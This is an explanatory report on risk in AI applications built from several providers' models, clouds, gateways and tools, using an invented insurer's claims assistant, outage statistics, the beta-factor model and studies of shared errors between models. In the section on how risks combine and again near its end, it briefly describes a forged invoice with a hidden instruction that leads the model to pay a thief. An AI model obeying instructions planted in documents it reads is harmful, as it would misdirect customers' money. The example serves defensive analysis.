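# Compound risk in AI systems built from several providers' components

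## What a multi-provider AI system consists of

A compound AI system is an application that combines one or more AI models with other software, data and tools. Examples include a shop's chatbot that looks up the returns policy before it answers and a coding assistant that can run the programs it writes. The term first appeared in a post from Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research, according to *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025), a survey of more than 220 papers. The survey represents such a system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C is the set of other components and D is the design that connects them. The design matters a good deal for risk, since two companies that buy the same models and database can face quite different dangers if only one lets the model send payments.

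A component is a separately supplied part of the system, such as a model, a database, a filter or a tool. A provider is the organisation that supplies or operates a component. Organisations run some components on their own machines and reach others through cloud platforms or outside companies' interfaces. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) observe in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that most production systems mix the two.

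Even a single model can involve several providers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the creators that train models, the hosts that run them for customers, and aggregators such as OpenRouter that offer many hosts' models through one interface. Anthropic, for instance, sells its Claude models on its own platform and through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A customer who buys access to Claude through Google may therefore depend on Anthropic for the model's behaviour and on Google for its availability.

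### Why organisations use several providers

Models differ in price and in what they do well. In OpenRouter data that Demirer and colleagues collected up to December 2025, open-source models cost roughly 90% less than closed ones with similar benchmark scores, and no single model led in every kind of use. A firm can save money by sending routine translation to a cheap model and keeping an expensive one for harder work. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (Costa, 2026) describes how the legal software company Harvey built its product on OpenAI's models alone, then tested alternatives in 2025. Seven models, including three from companies other than OpenAI, beat Harvey's original system on its own legal benchmark. Google's Gemini did best at drafting and OpenAI's o3 did best at pre-trial analysis. Harvey now divides its work among three companies' models.

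Companies also use several providers for resilience and bargaining power. Goldman Sachs built its internal assistant to work with models from four companies and describes this as protection against dependence on one vendor. JPMorgan designed its portal, which serves more than 200,000 employees, so that it could switch between outside models. Being able to leave a vendor strengthens a customer's position when renewing a contract. In a survey by Zapier, which sells software for connecting AI products, 44% of enterprises said they used several AI vendors to spread risk, and 42% kept contingency plans for events such as price or contract changes. Costa notes that Morgan Stanley instead deliberately chose a deep partnership with OpenAI alone.

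Estimates of how common the practice is depend on what is counted. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 large companies and found that 81% of the companies used three or more model families, including models still in testing, up from 68% less than a year earlier. The survey's publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, invests in OpenAI, and it warns that its non-random sample may over-represent advanced users. Usage records show less reliance on multiple models. Demirer and colleagues found that about half of firms used more than one model in a given month by mid-2025, and that most of those firms still put over 90% of their usage on a single model. They interpret this as experimentation. But firms that use a second model only when the main one fails would have similar usage records,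 so the records cannot show how many firms keep a backup. The records also count models rather than companies, so a firm using two OpenAI models is counted as using more than one.

### An insurer's claims assistant

In an invented example, a home insurer runs an assistant that answers customers' questions about claims, reads the documents they upload and pays small claims. The assistant has eight components.

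| Component | Who runs it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Application hosting | Cloud A | Runs the insurer's own application code |
| Gateway | The insurer, using open-source software | Sends requests to the model providers and stores the keys for them |
| Primary model | Company P | Writes answers and requests actions from tools |
| Backup model | Cloud B, which hosts company Q's model | Takes over when the primary model fails |
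| Retrieval database | A database company | Stores policy documents and finds relevant passages |
| Guardrail model | A specialist vendor | Checks draft answers and blocks those it judges unsafe |
| Document-reading tool server | A document-processing company | Turns invoices and reports into text |
| Payments tool server | A payments company | Sends money to claimants |

The guardrail vendor rents its computers from cloud B, so cloud B is a sub-supplier to the insurer (a company that supplies one of its providers). Cloud B is also a direct provider, since the insurer pays it to host the backup model. The insurer's records show only the direct relationship. The insurer does not yet know that the vendor uses cloud B, because its contract for the guardrail names only the vendor.

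Much of this resembles what insurers already do. The European Union's insurance regulator, EIOPA (2026), surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, although most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. They used it for tasks such as extracting data from invoices and medical reports, and they relied heavily on outside providers. The law firm DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) reports that 38% of respondents supplied their models with text from a retrieval system, and that some already had chatbots giving customers information about claims. The payments tool is the ambitious part of the example, because only 84 of the 957 uses that insurers reported involved agents (systems that act with some autonomy), and most of those were at an early stage.

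### One claim, step by step

Suppose that a customer's pipe bursts. The customer uploads a plumber's invoice and asks whether the policy covers it.

The message arrives at the application. The insurer wrote the application and controls what it does, but cloud A controls the machines it runs on. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on compound AI systems, points out that the owner of a platform can have access to its privileged software or physical access to its hardware. Cloud A could therefore in principle read the message, even if its contract forbids it.

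Company P did not train its model on this customer's policy, so the application has to retrieve the relevant wording and supply it to the model, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The insurer has already split its policy documents into short passages and converted each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The application converts the customer's question in the same way, and the database returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's vector. The database company controls this service, holds the policy documents, and receives a version of every question.

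The application now combines the question, the passages and the insurer's standing instructions into a prompt and sends it to the gateway. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how PayPal's gateway to more than 100 models handles such a request. The gateway identifies the caller, looks up where the requested model runs and checks that the caller may use it. It then fetches the provider's key, checks the spending limits and translates the request into the provider's format. The application never holds the key, which is convenient for security teams but makes the gateway a valuable target. For sensitive uses, the gateway scans the prompt for personal and payment data before sending it to an outside provider. It can block the request, delete the data or replace the data with stand-ins that it later swaps back for the originals. If the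 scan cannot finish, the gateway does not send the request.

The insurer's staff control the settings of the claims gateway, though they did not write its code, and anyone who controls the gateway can see every prompt in full. The settings determine which failures trigger a fallback, the use of a second component when the first fails. According to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026), a gateway decides for each request which provider and endpoint to use and whether to fall back. So the list of companies that receive a customer's data can change from one minute to the next. Company P gets the prompt if its service is working; otherwise the prompt goes to cloud B, where company Q's model runs.

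Company P's model handles this request. Company P controls the model and the computers it runs on, and receives the whole prompt. The model cannot read the invoice itself, so it outputs a structured request for the document-reading tool. The application turns that request into a call to the tool server, which returns the text of the invoice for the model to use. The document-processing company controls this step and sees the full invoice, including the customer's name and address. The model then finds that the policy covers the damage and outputs a second request, for a payment. The payments company receives the amount and the customer's bank details but never sees the conversation.

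Finally, the draft answer goes to the guardrail model. The vendor controls the model and its updates, while the insurer chooses which categories of content to block. The vendor sees the draft and any personal details in it, and cloud B may too. Cesarano and Monperrus note that guardrails can block an answer, rewrite it or trigger another attempt, so a deployed system can behave quite differently from the same model tested alone. Here the draft passes, and the application shows it to the customer.

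Seven outside companies have handled part of this claim. The insurer knows about six of them: cloud A, the database company, company P, the document-processing company, the payments company and the guardrail vendor. The seventh is cloud B. Data and commands cross a trust boundary whenever they pass between components that different parties control. The insurer can inspect its own side of each boundary, but for the other side it mostly relies on contracts, certificates and the provider's word.

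The amount of information a company receives doesn't reliably indicate how much harm could start there. The payments company receives very little information, yet its server can move money. The database company has no contact with customers, but the passages it returns shape every answer about cover. Security engineers use the term blast radius for everything an attacker or a fault can reach from one compromised or failed component. The database's blast radius includes the stored documents, the answers that depend on them and, because the model acts on what it retrieves, some of the payments. RAND's *How AI Architecture Shapes Security Risk* argues more generally that risk depends on how an organisation builds a model into a system and what it connects the model to, as well as on what the model can do.

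### Reliance on components outside an organisation's control

The insurer's ignorance about cloud B is probably not unusual. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC), examines how organisations understand the origins of their AI systems. It describes a growing reliance on parts that the deploying organisation does not directly control, such as open-source libraries, cloud infrastructure and other companies' models. It reports that 78% of participants said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and that 28% had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

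These percentages are based on very few people. The researchers combined desk research with a multiple-choice survey of 18 people from 13 organisations and a September 2025 workshop attended by 17. If the survey is the base, 78% is 14 people and 28% is five, and some organisations must have had more than one respondent. The participants were also not a cross-section of business. Their organisations included Microsoft, Cisco, BAE Systems and Lloyds Banking Group, and the workshop drew on partners of the British security laboratory that supported the work. Such people probably know more than most about their suppliers, which makes their answers rather striking, but the study does not show how common the problem is across the economy. It is better evidence that well-informed organisations can have this blind spot than for any particular percentage.

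### How the risks combine

Risks in a system like the insurer's combine in three ways.

- Every needed part must work: if the retrieval database goes down, the assistant cannot answer questions about cover, even though the other seven components are running.
- Parts share a cause of failure: an outage at cloud B stops the backup model and the guardrail model at the same moment.
- One part's output or access harms another: a forged invoice contains a hidden instruction, the document-reading tool passes it along as ordinary text, and the model requests a payment to a thief.

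Shared causes, which engineers study as common-cause failure, are the hardest of these to notice from a list of contracts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks in critical infrastructure, warns that a compromised AI supply chain can create a common risk for otherwise unconnected organisations. Something similar can happen inside one organisation. PayPal runs both its gateway and its self-operated open-weight models on Google's cloud. Where it can, it also reaches Gemini and Claude through Google's platform. PayPal spreads the gateway over several regions and reports 99.999% availability, so the arrangement has evidently served it well, but the number of model companies reveals little about how many independent systems their models run on.

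Harm can pass from one component to another without any component breaking down. In the forged-invoice case, the document reader transcribes correctly and the payments server pays as instructed. The weakness is in the connection, where the model treats text from a stranger's document as if the insurer had written it. RAND states that most real-world failures begin in the code that connects the parts, not in the model, but it gives no count to support this.

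A measure that reduces one of these risks can increase another. The backup model helps when company P has an outage, but it also means that a second model company's system may process customers' claims and that the gateway has a second key to protect. The guardrail model catches some harmful answers but is one more part that can fail. The insurer must decide what happens when the guardrail does not respond. PayPal faced the same choice for each part of its gateway, which rejects requests when an access or data-protection check fails but handles them as usual when traffic monitoring fails. If the insurer withholds every answer that the guardrail has not checked, an outage at cloud B will stop the assistant even when company P's model is working normally. If it lets unchecked answers through, the assistant will run without the filter during such an outage.

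## How outages combine, and why backups fail together

The insurer's choice between stopping the assistant and running it without its filter matters more if outages are frequent. Reliability engineers measure outages by availability, the share of time a component works. A component with 99.9% availability is down for about 44 minutes in a 730-hour month, and one with 99.5% for 3 hours and 39 minutes. An application that needs many components at once is down whenever any one of them is, so its total downtime can be much longer than any single component's.

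### Chains and fallback pairs

To settle a claim, the assistant needs seven of its eight components: all except the backup model. Suppose for now that their outages are independent, so that a failure of one makes a failure of another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all of them are working at a given moment is then the product of their availabilities:

A(chain) = A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ

If the primary model is available 99.5% of the time and each of the other six components 99.9%, their combined availability is 0.999⁶ × 0.995, or 98.9%. The assistant is down for about 8 hours a month, although the primary model is down for less than four.

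A fallback pair fails only when both members are down, so in this case the unavailabilities multiply:

A(pair) = 1 − (1 − A₁) × (1 − A₂)

Two models that are each available 99.5% of the time would both be down for 0.005 × 0.005 of the time, or about one minute a month. Replacing the single model with this pair cuts the assistant's downtime from 8 hours a month to about 4.4, nearly all of it from the other six components. Adding a third model would cut the insurer's downtime by only about another minute a month, while adding a second retrieval database would cut it by more than 40 minutes.

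Real outages are not fully independent, and this matters much more for fallback pairs than for chains. When two components in a chain are down at the same time, the overlap counts only once toward the assistant's downtime. If the outages of the insurer's seven components never overlapped, the assistant would be down for 8.03 hours a month, so the 8-hour estimate is already close to the worst case. A fallback pair is down only when both models are down. If the two models always failed together, the pair would be down for 219 minutes a month instead of one.

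The pair formula also leaves out the time it takes to switch to the backup. If company P's 219 minutes of monthly downtime came as three outages, and the gateway needed five minutes to detect each one, customers would lose a total of 15 minutes of service before their requests went to the backup. The insurer can measure the actual delay only with a failover drill.

### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers ran into the problem of coinciding failures decades ago. Reactors have duplicate pumps, valves and generators, but two pumps of the same design can share a manufacturing defect, a maintenance mistake or a flooded room. In the mid-1970s Karl Fleming, of the reactor company General Atomic, proposed the beta-factor model as a simple correction. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β that hits both members of the pair and a remainder that hits one member alone. If each member is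 unavailable for a fraction Q of the time, the pair is unavailable for

Q(pair) = βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

The βQ term is the shared downtime, and the squared term is the time when both members are down for separate reasons. With Q = 0.005 and β = 0.1, the terms are 0.0005 and 0.00002, so the model pair is down for about 23 minutes a month, compared with about 1 minute if the models failed independently. Shared failures make up a tenth of each model's downtime but 96% of the pair's.

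| β | Both models down, per month | Whole assistant down, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 minute | 4.4 hours |
| 0.01 | 3 minutes | 4.4 hours |
| 0.1 | 23 minutes | 4.7 hours |
| 0.5 | 110 minutes | 6.2 hours |
| 1 (always together) | 219 minutes | 8.0 hours |

The value of 0.1 is only an illustration. Engineers often use values between 0.01 and 0.1 for duplicated hardware, where they have failure records for many similar machines. Much less public data exists on model providers' failures.

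The formula is also crude. It treats both components as equally reliable and as either working or not. It uses the fraction of failures they share as the fraction of downtime they share, which is inaccurate if shared failures last longer than ordinary ones. When engineers apply it to three components, they assume that a shared cause disables all three, so the formula would give the insurer the same 22 minutes of shared downtime even with a third model provider. Later versions of the model add parameters for causes that disable only two of the three components, but estimating those parameters takes even more data.

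### How often model services fail

For *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025) collected every outage and incident report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI had posted on their status pages up to the end of August 2024. The eight services studied include ChatGPT, Claude, and the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs, which software such as the insurer's gateway uses to send requests to a model. Mean availability ranged from 99.59% for Character.AI to 99.94% for OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out models. Services typically took about an hour to recover from an incident. More than 90% of incidents ended within ten hours, but 6% to 8% lasted over a day.

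Availability percentages depend on how a company counts partial outages, in which only some users get errors. Operators such as OpenAI count a minute of partial outage as 0.3 of a minute. Claude had 3,017 minutes of outage in the study period, but 983 after this weighting. Counting every minute in full would lower its availability from 99.84% to about 99.5%.

These figures are now out of date because the services have grown and changed a great deal. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the 90-day uptime figures that the companies were publishing on 4 September 2026: 99.64% for ChatGPT, 99.94% for OpenAI's APIs, 99.4% for the Claude website and 99.5% for the Claude API. The 99.5% in the insurer's example is therefore realistic. OpenAI's coding tool Codex was listed at 100%, although OpenAI had logged an incident affecting four of its components the day before, so a figure of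 100% does not mean that nobody had trouble.

A much-quoted 2026 count by Ookla, whose website Downdetector collects outage reports from the public, suggests a sharp decline in the reliability of AI assistants. According to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, the company counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its median number of daily reports in the United States. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot rose from 6 days in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

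This count measures complaints, not uptime. A service that gains users quickly will collect more reports for the same fault, and Claude's daily reports tripled between February and March 2026. A service with a high median needs many more reports to reach ten times that level. The count is good evidence that more people were noticing failures, particularly at Anthropic, but it can't be converted into a percentage for the availability formulas.

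### What goes wrong inside a provider

Only about 6% of the status-page incident reports that Chu and colleagues collected explained what had gone wrong. Two studies of Microsoft's internal records are more informative. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024. Infrastructure problems caused 27% of the severe incidents, configuration problems 25% and code bugs 22%. Customers' misuse and operators' mistakes caused the rest. People rather than automatic monitors first reported 38% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 14% for Microsoft's other cloud services. Engineers also took about 1.7 times as long to bring the AI incidents under control.

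In 14.5% of the severe incidents, the main symptom was bad output from a service that otherwise appeared to work. For example, a faulty graphics processor could produce gibberish. A gateway that switches to a fallback only when it receives an error message would pass the gibberish on.

In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) analysed 156 incidents from April to June 2025. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and runs requests through it, and most of those were timeouts or cases where the engine ran out of resources. All but six incidents affected a single endpoint, meaning one address where a model receives requests. That suggests most failures stay narrow enough for a backup to help. However, the study covers severity levels 2 and 2.5 on a scale where 0 is the most critical, so it would miss the largest outages,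 which are presumably the most likely to hit several endpoints.

Microsoft's engineers ended only 2.7% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied, and 4.5% of those in the 2025 study, by moving traffic elsewhere. When automatic rerouting succeeds, there may be no severe incident to record, so these figures don't show how often rerouting works.

### Outages on the same day

A backup from the same company can be a poor one. Chu and colleagues found that 72% of Anthropic's incidents affected all three of its services. OpenAI's services were better separated, with only 8% of its incidents affecting all four and 58% affecting just one.

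The researchers saw no correlation between different companies' outages and concluded that users could make one company's service the backup for another's, but their counts are less clear. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days, or 24%, compared with about 11% of all days in its record. By chance alone, the two would share about three outage days, and they would share seven or more only about 4% of the time. Outages of the APIs, which matter more to a business like the insurer, overlapped less often than chance would predict. OpenAI's API had an outage on 1 of the Anthropic API's 25 outage days, or 4%, compared with about 7% of all days.

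The numbers are too small for either result to settle much. Two outages on the same day may also be hours apart, although some do overlap. On 4 June 2024, during the study period, ChatGPT, Claude and the search service Perplexity all failed in one morning, according to Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024).

The working week may explain part of the excess for ChatGPT and Claude. Both companies' incidents clustered on weekdays, mostly between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. If two services tend to fail in the same hours, their outages will coincide more often than the pair formula predicts, even if they share no equipment.

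### The outages of 3 September 2026

On the morning of 3 September 2026, Claude, ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed within 90 minutes of one another. Outages of single services are common, but it was unusual for all three to go down at once, as Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway*.

CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that Claude's errors began at about 13:23 UTC and Grok's at 13:30. Anthropic announced an investigation at 13:26, according to the copy of its status entry in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). It then listed seven affected models, only two of which were still failing by 15:25. The impact ended at 16:16. eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that Grok's outage was the longest of the three, at 3 hours and 37 minutes.

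The timing of ChatGPT's outage is less clear. OpenAI told reporters that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex from 14:43 to 15:17, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). OpenAI's status page, as copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), shows elevated errors from 14:58 to 16:55. Xinhua treats these as two separate periods of disruption.

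| Service | Outage (UTC) | Cause the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:26 to 16:16 | Infrastructure issue |
| Grok | 13:30 to about 17:07 | Outage at its Memphis compute centre |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 to 15:17 (company statement); 14:58 to 16:55 (status page) | Routing error |

SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users, but did not disclose what had failed in Memphis (Bell, 2026, *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*). Anthropic is an obvious candidate for one of those partners because in May 2026 it agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 graphics processors, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) describes that capacity as serving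 both training and inference, which means running finished models for users. A failure there could therefore have interrupted live requests to Claude.

Claude and Grok failed about seven minutes apart, and a common cause is plausible but unconfirmed. The apology named no partner, and no company has linked the incidents. Anthropic also recorded a separate 19-minute problem with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, that ended more than half an hour before Grok failed. The evidence that ChatGPT shared that cause is weaker, since a routing error sounds like OpenAI's own fault. Some coverage blamed Microsoft's Azure cloud in the eastern United States, but Notebookcheck found no entry for that region on that day in Microsoft's official history.

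### What the overlap says about β

ChatGPT's published availability was 99.64%, and the Claude website's was 99.4%. If their outages were independent, both would be down at the same time for 0.0036 × 0.006 of the time, or 2.8 minutes in 90 days. On 3 September, their outages overlapped for 34 minutes according to OpenAI's statement and 78 minutes according to its status page, which are 12 and 28 times the 2.8 minutes. If the two OpenAI records are treated as one continuous outage, the overlap was 93 minutes.

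That is weaker evidence against independence than it looks, because outages come in blocks. Two independent services would go for years without any overlap and then have a long one. An average of 2.8 minutes a quarter is the same as one 34-minute overlap every three years, or one 78-minute overlap every seven. If both services had all their outages in the same 40 hours of the week, the expected overlap would rise to about 12 minutes a quarter, and overlaps of these lengths would come more often. There are also several pairs of large providers, and journalists will write about whichever pair happens to fail together.

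Estimates of β from this event range from 4% to 17%. ChatGPT's published figure implies about 467 minutes of downtime in 90 days, and the overlap was 7% of that using the 34-minute figure, or 17% using the 78-minute figure. For Claude, with about 778 minutes of downtime, the shares were 4% and 10%. These estimates assume that the failures shared a cause. If they did not, the overlap belongs in the squared term of the formula and can't be used to estimate β. The estimate would have been zero if no such event had occurred in those 90 days.

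A usable estimate would need data on several years of overlapping outages, including the short ones that nobody reported, with a confirmed cause for each. September's overlap was one of at least two reported that year. *ChatGPT and Claude down for users in global outage* (Moorhouse, 2026) described another on 20 April.

### Routes to joint failure

Even without a good estimate of β, a customer can look for ways its own providers might fail together. The best-documented way is through a shared cloud. On 20 October 2025, a fault in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses, cut off access to DynamoDB, a database service run by Amazon's cloud division AWS. Other Amazon services rely on DynamoDB, so the failure spread well beyond the applications that used it directly. According to IEEE ComSoc, Downdetector received more than 315,000 reports in the United States.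 Nine days later, a failure of Azure Front Door, which Microsoft uses to direct incoming web traffic, led to nearly 96,000 reports. An application with its login system or database in the affected part of Amazon's cloud could have stopped working no matter how many model companies it had contracts with.

Two companies can use the same cloud and still have outages at different times. Anthropic and Character.AI both relied on Google's cloud during the period Chu and colleagues studied, yet the records contain no day when both had an outage. A cloud has many regions and services, and two customers may depend on different ones. The insurer would need to know which parts of cloud B each supplier uses, including the guardrail vendor. If company P also rented computers there, one fault could stop the primary model, the backup model and the guardrail together.

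Model companies also rent computers from their competitors. A customer who bought access to both Claude and Grok, so that one could serve as a backup for the other, might have both running in Tennessee. ITPro reports that Anthropic also relies on infrastructure from Amazon, Google, Broadcom and Microsoft. Having several suppliers limits what Anthropic loses when one fails, but it gives Anthropic more suppliers in common with other model companies and makes the overlaps harder for a customer to trace.

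A company can lose rented computing capacity even when nothing has broken. In *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, Willison (2026) quotes Musk as reserving the right to reclaim the rented computers if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. Willison calls this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic and presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

The insurer reaches both of its models through one gateway. At 99.9% availability, the gateway is down for 44 minutes a month, almost twice as long as the model pair with β = 0.1. The 99.999% availability that PayPal reports would reduce this to less than half a minute, though few insurers are likely to match PayPal's engineering.

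A wrong setting can do as much damage as a crash. OpenAI traced a ChatGPT outage of about 40 minutes to a configuration change that sent far more traffic than intended to a small part of its capacity. The overloaded machines rejected requests or took too long to answer, and existing safeguards did not prevent this. A customer's gateway could cause the same problem on a smaller scale by sending all its traffic to a backup account with a low request limit.

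When one provider fails, its users can overload another by switching to it. ITPro describes speculation on the social network X that people shut out of Grok and Claude on 3 September switched to ChatGPT and brought it down. OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error, so this remains a guess, but such overloads can happen. If two equally large providers each run at 60% of capacity and one fails, the other faces demand of 120% of its capacity if all the users switch. Automatic retries add to the load. A program that retries each failed request three times can quadruple the number of requests it sends to a provider that is already struggling.

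Spare capacity is scarce in this industry. Exhausted resources caused about one in six of the incidents in the 2025 Microsoft study, and Ranganathan and colleagues describe spare graphics processors as the limiting factor in recovering from infrastructure failures. When bursts of traffic overwhelmed some models, Microsoft capped the number of waiting requests and slowed down individual customers. Measures like these protect the service by turning some requests away, which may include requests from customers who have just switched from a failed competitor.

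An overload that spreads this way is a cascade rather than a common-cause failure, because one provider's outage causes the other's, so the beta factor does not describe it well. The risk depends on how many other customers have chosen the same backup and how quickly they switch to it, and the insurer cannot observe either.

### Whether a second provider still helps

The evidence mostly supports the argument that a second provider is still worth having because outages that coincide seldom match in extent or length. Claude's outage on 3 September lasted 170 minutes, and ChatGPT was failing for between 34 and 93 of them, so a person who switched to ChatGPT would have had a working service for roughly half to four-fifths of the time. Google's Gemini had no officially confirmed outage, although Downdetector received about 500 reports for it.

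The insurer might have done even better, because it would use APIs and not the ChatGPT website. Anthropic's outage did affect its API. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI's incident affected 15 components of ChatGPT and four of Codex, and these accounts don't list OpenAI's API among the affected products. A business with the Claude API as its primary and the OpenAI API as its backup may therefore not have lost both at once, despite the reported overlap.

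Partial outages strengthen the case for a backup provider. Of the 30 Claude outages in Chu and colleagues' data, 28 were partial. If one provider is rejecting 30% of requests and another is rejecting 20%, a gateway that tries both will fail on only 6%, provided the rejections are unrelated. Even with a β of 0.5, far higher than engineers normally use for hardware, a backup would halve the downtime that comes from the model.

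So a backup model is usually worth having, but the reply doesn't justify expecting the very high availability that the simple pair formula gives. A target of 99.99% allows about 4.4 minutes of downtime a month. Two models at 99.5% can meet it only if β is below about 0.015, and nobody has the data to show that β is that low. For an insurer, the timing of a joint outage also matters. Three hours without a model on the morning after a storm, when thousands of customers are filing claims, would do more harm than three hours spread over quiet nights through the year.

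Switching to a backup model can itself cause problems when the assistant takes actions. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests that Microsoft's front end reported as timed out even though the servers behind it eventually finished the work. Suppose company P's model has requested a payment and the payments company has sent the money, but the next call to the model times out. If the application restarts the claim with the backup model, that model may request the payment again. The customer is then paid twice unless the application or the payments server recognises the repeat.

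Many of Microsoft's severe incidents involved bad output from a service that appeared healthy, so the insurer also needs a rule for switching to the backup that doesn't depend entirely on error messages. Comparing the primary model's answer with the backup's would catch gibberish from a faulty processor, but not a mistake that both models make.

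## Why models from different companies make the same mistakes

When two working models make the same mistake, nothing in the system reports a failure. Suppose the insurer uses company Q's model both as a backup during outages and to check the answers company P's model gives about cover. If a policy excludes damage from slow leaks and both models miss the exclusion, the second model's agreement makes the wrong answer look safer, and the assistant pays a claim it should have refused.

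Companies use some models as checkers, which look for errors in another model's answer before anyone acts on it. They use others as judges, which grade answers, often to help a company decide which model to buy. In a voting system, several models answer the same question and the system uses the most common answer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes having one model check another as a default tool of AI oversight, because models are cheaper and faster than human reviewers.

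These arrangements work only if the second model is often right when the first is wrong. The usual calculations go further and treat the models' errors as independent, just as the simple formula for a fallback pair treats outages. Under that assumption, if three models are each wrong 5% of the time, at least two of them are wrong together only 0.7% of the time, which makes voting very effective. Buying the second model from another company is supposed to make the errors independent, since different engineers and different data ought to produce different mistakes.

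### The precedent of N-version programming

Software engineers tested the same assumption on human programmers in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority's output. Airbus used a two-program variant in the A310's wing-flap controls, where the system disconnected if the programs disagreed.

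For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work among themselves. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a common set would not remove the faults the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

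Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, when independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared faults were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The preliminary analysis found no shared fault confined to one university.

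Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misdescribing it. Knight and Leveson had concluded only that voting may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that voting is useless, and their conclusion applied to one small program.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems that write software. They used 23 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Joint failures occurred on 429 of the million inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the faulty programs drew a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is not always the same circle.

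Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. These averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the single-program failures, and two decent partners can easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

### How often language models share errors

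*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in the answers of more than 350 language models. Two accurate models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. They used two public leaderboards, one run by Stanford University and one by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a third test, models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers compared some of these ratings with their own.

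| Dataset | Models | Items | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm (Stanford) | 71 | 14,042 questions | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 questions | 42% | 13% |
| Résumés | 20 | 1,800 résumé and job pairs | Not applicable: models gave scores | Not applicable |

On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, 97.5% of model pairs agreed more often than they would by random guessing. On Hugging Face, where most questions have nine wrong options, every pair did. In the résumé test, the gaps between the models' scores and the human scores correlated at roughly 0.65, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

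Whether two models came from the same company made little difference to how often they agreed on their errors. On Helm, models from the same company agreed only 2.2 percentage points more often, after allowing for accuracy. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture (the underlying design of the model) added another 7.6. In the résumé test, the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from zero.

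Accuracy mattered more on Helm. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement on errors rose by about 14 points. This is a problem for buyers, who want both models to be accurate. Buyers also can't always tell from company names how different two models are. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

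Shared errors also distort the scores that judge models give. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key, so it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. An insurer that used company Q's model to choose between suppliers could end up picking the one whose model most resembles company Q's.

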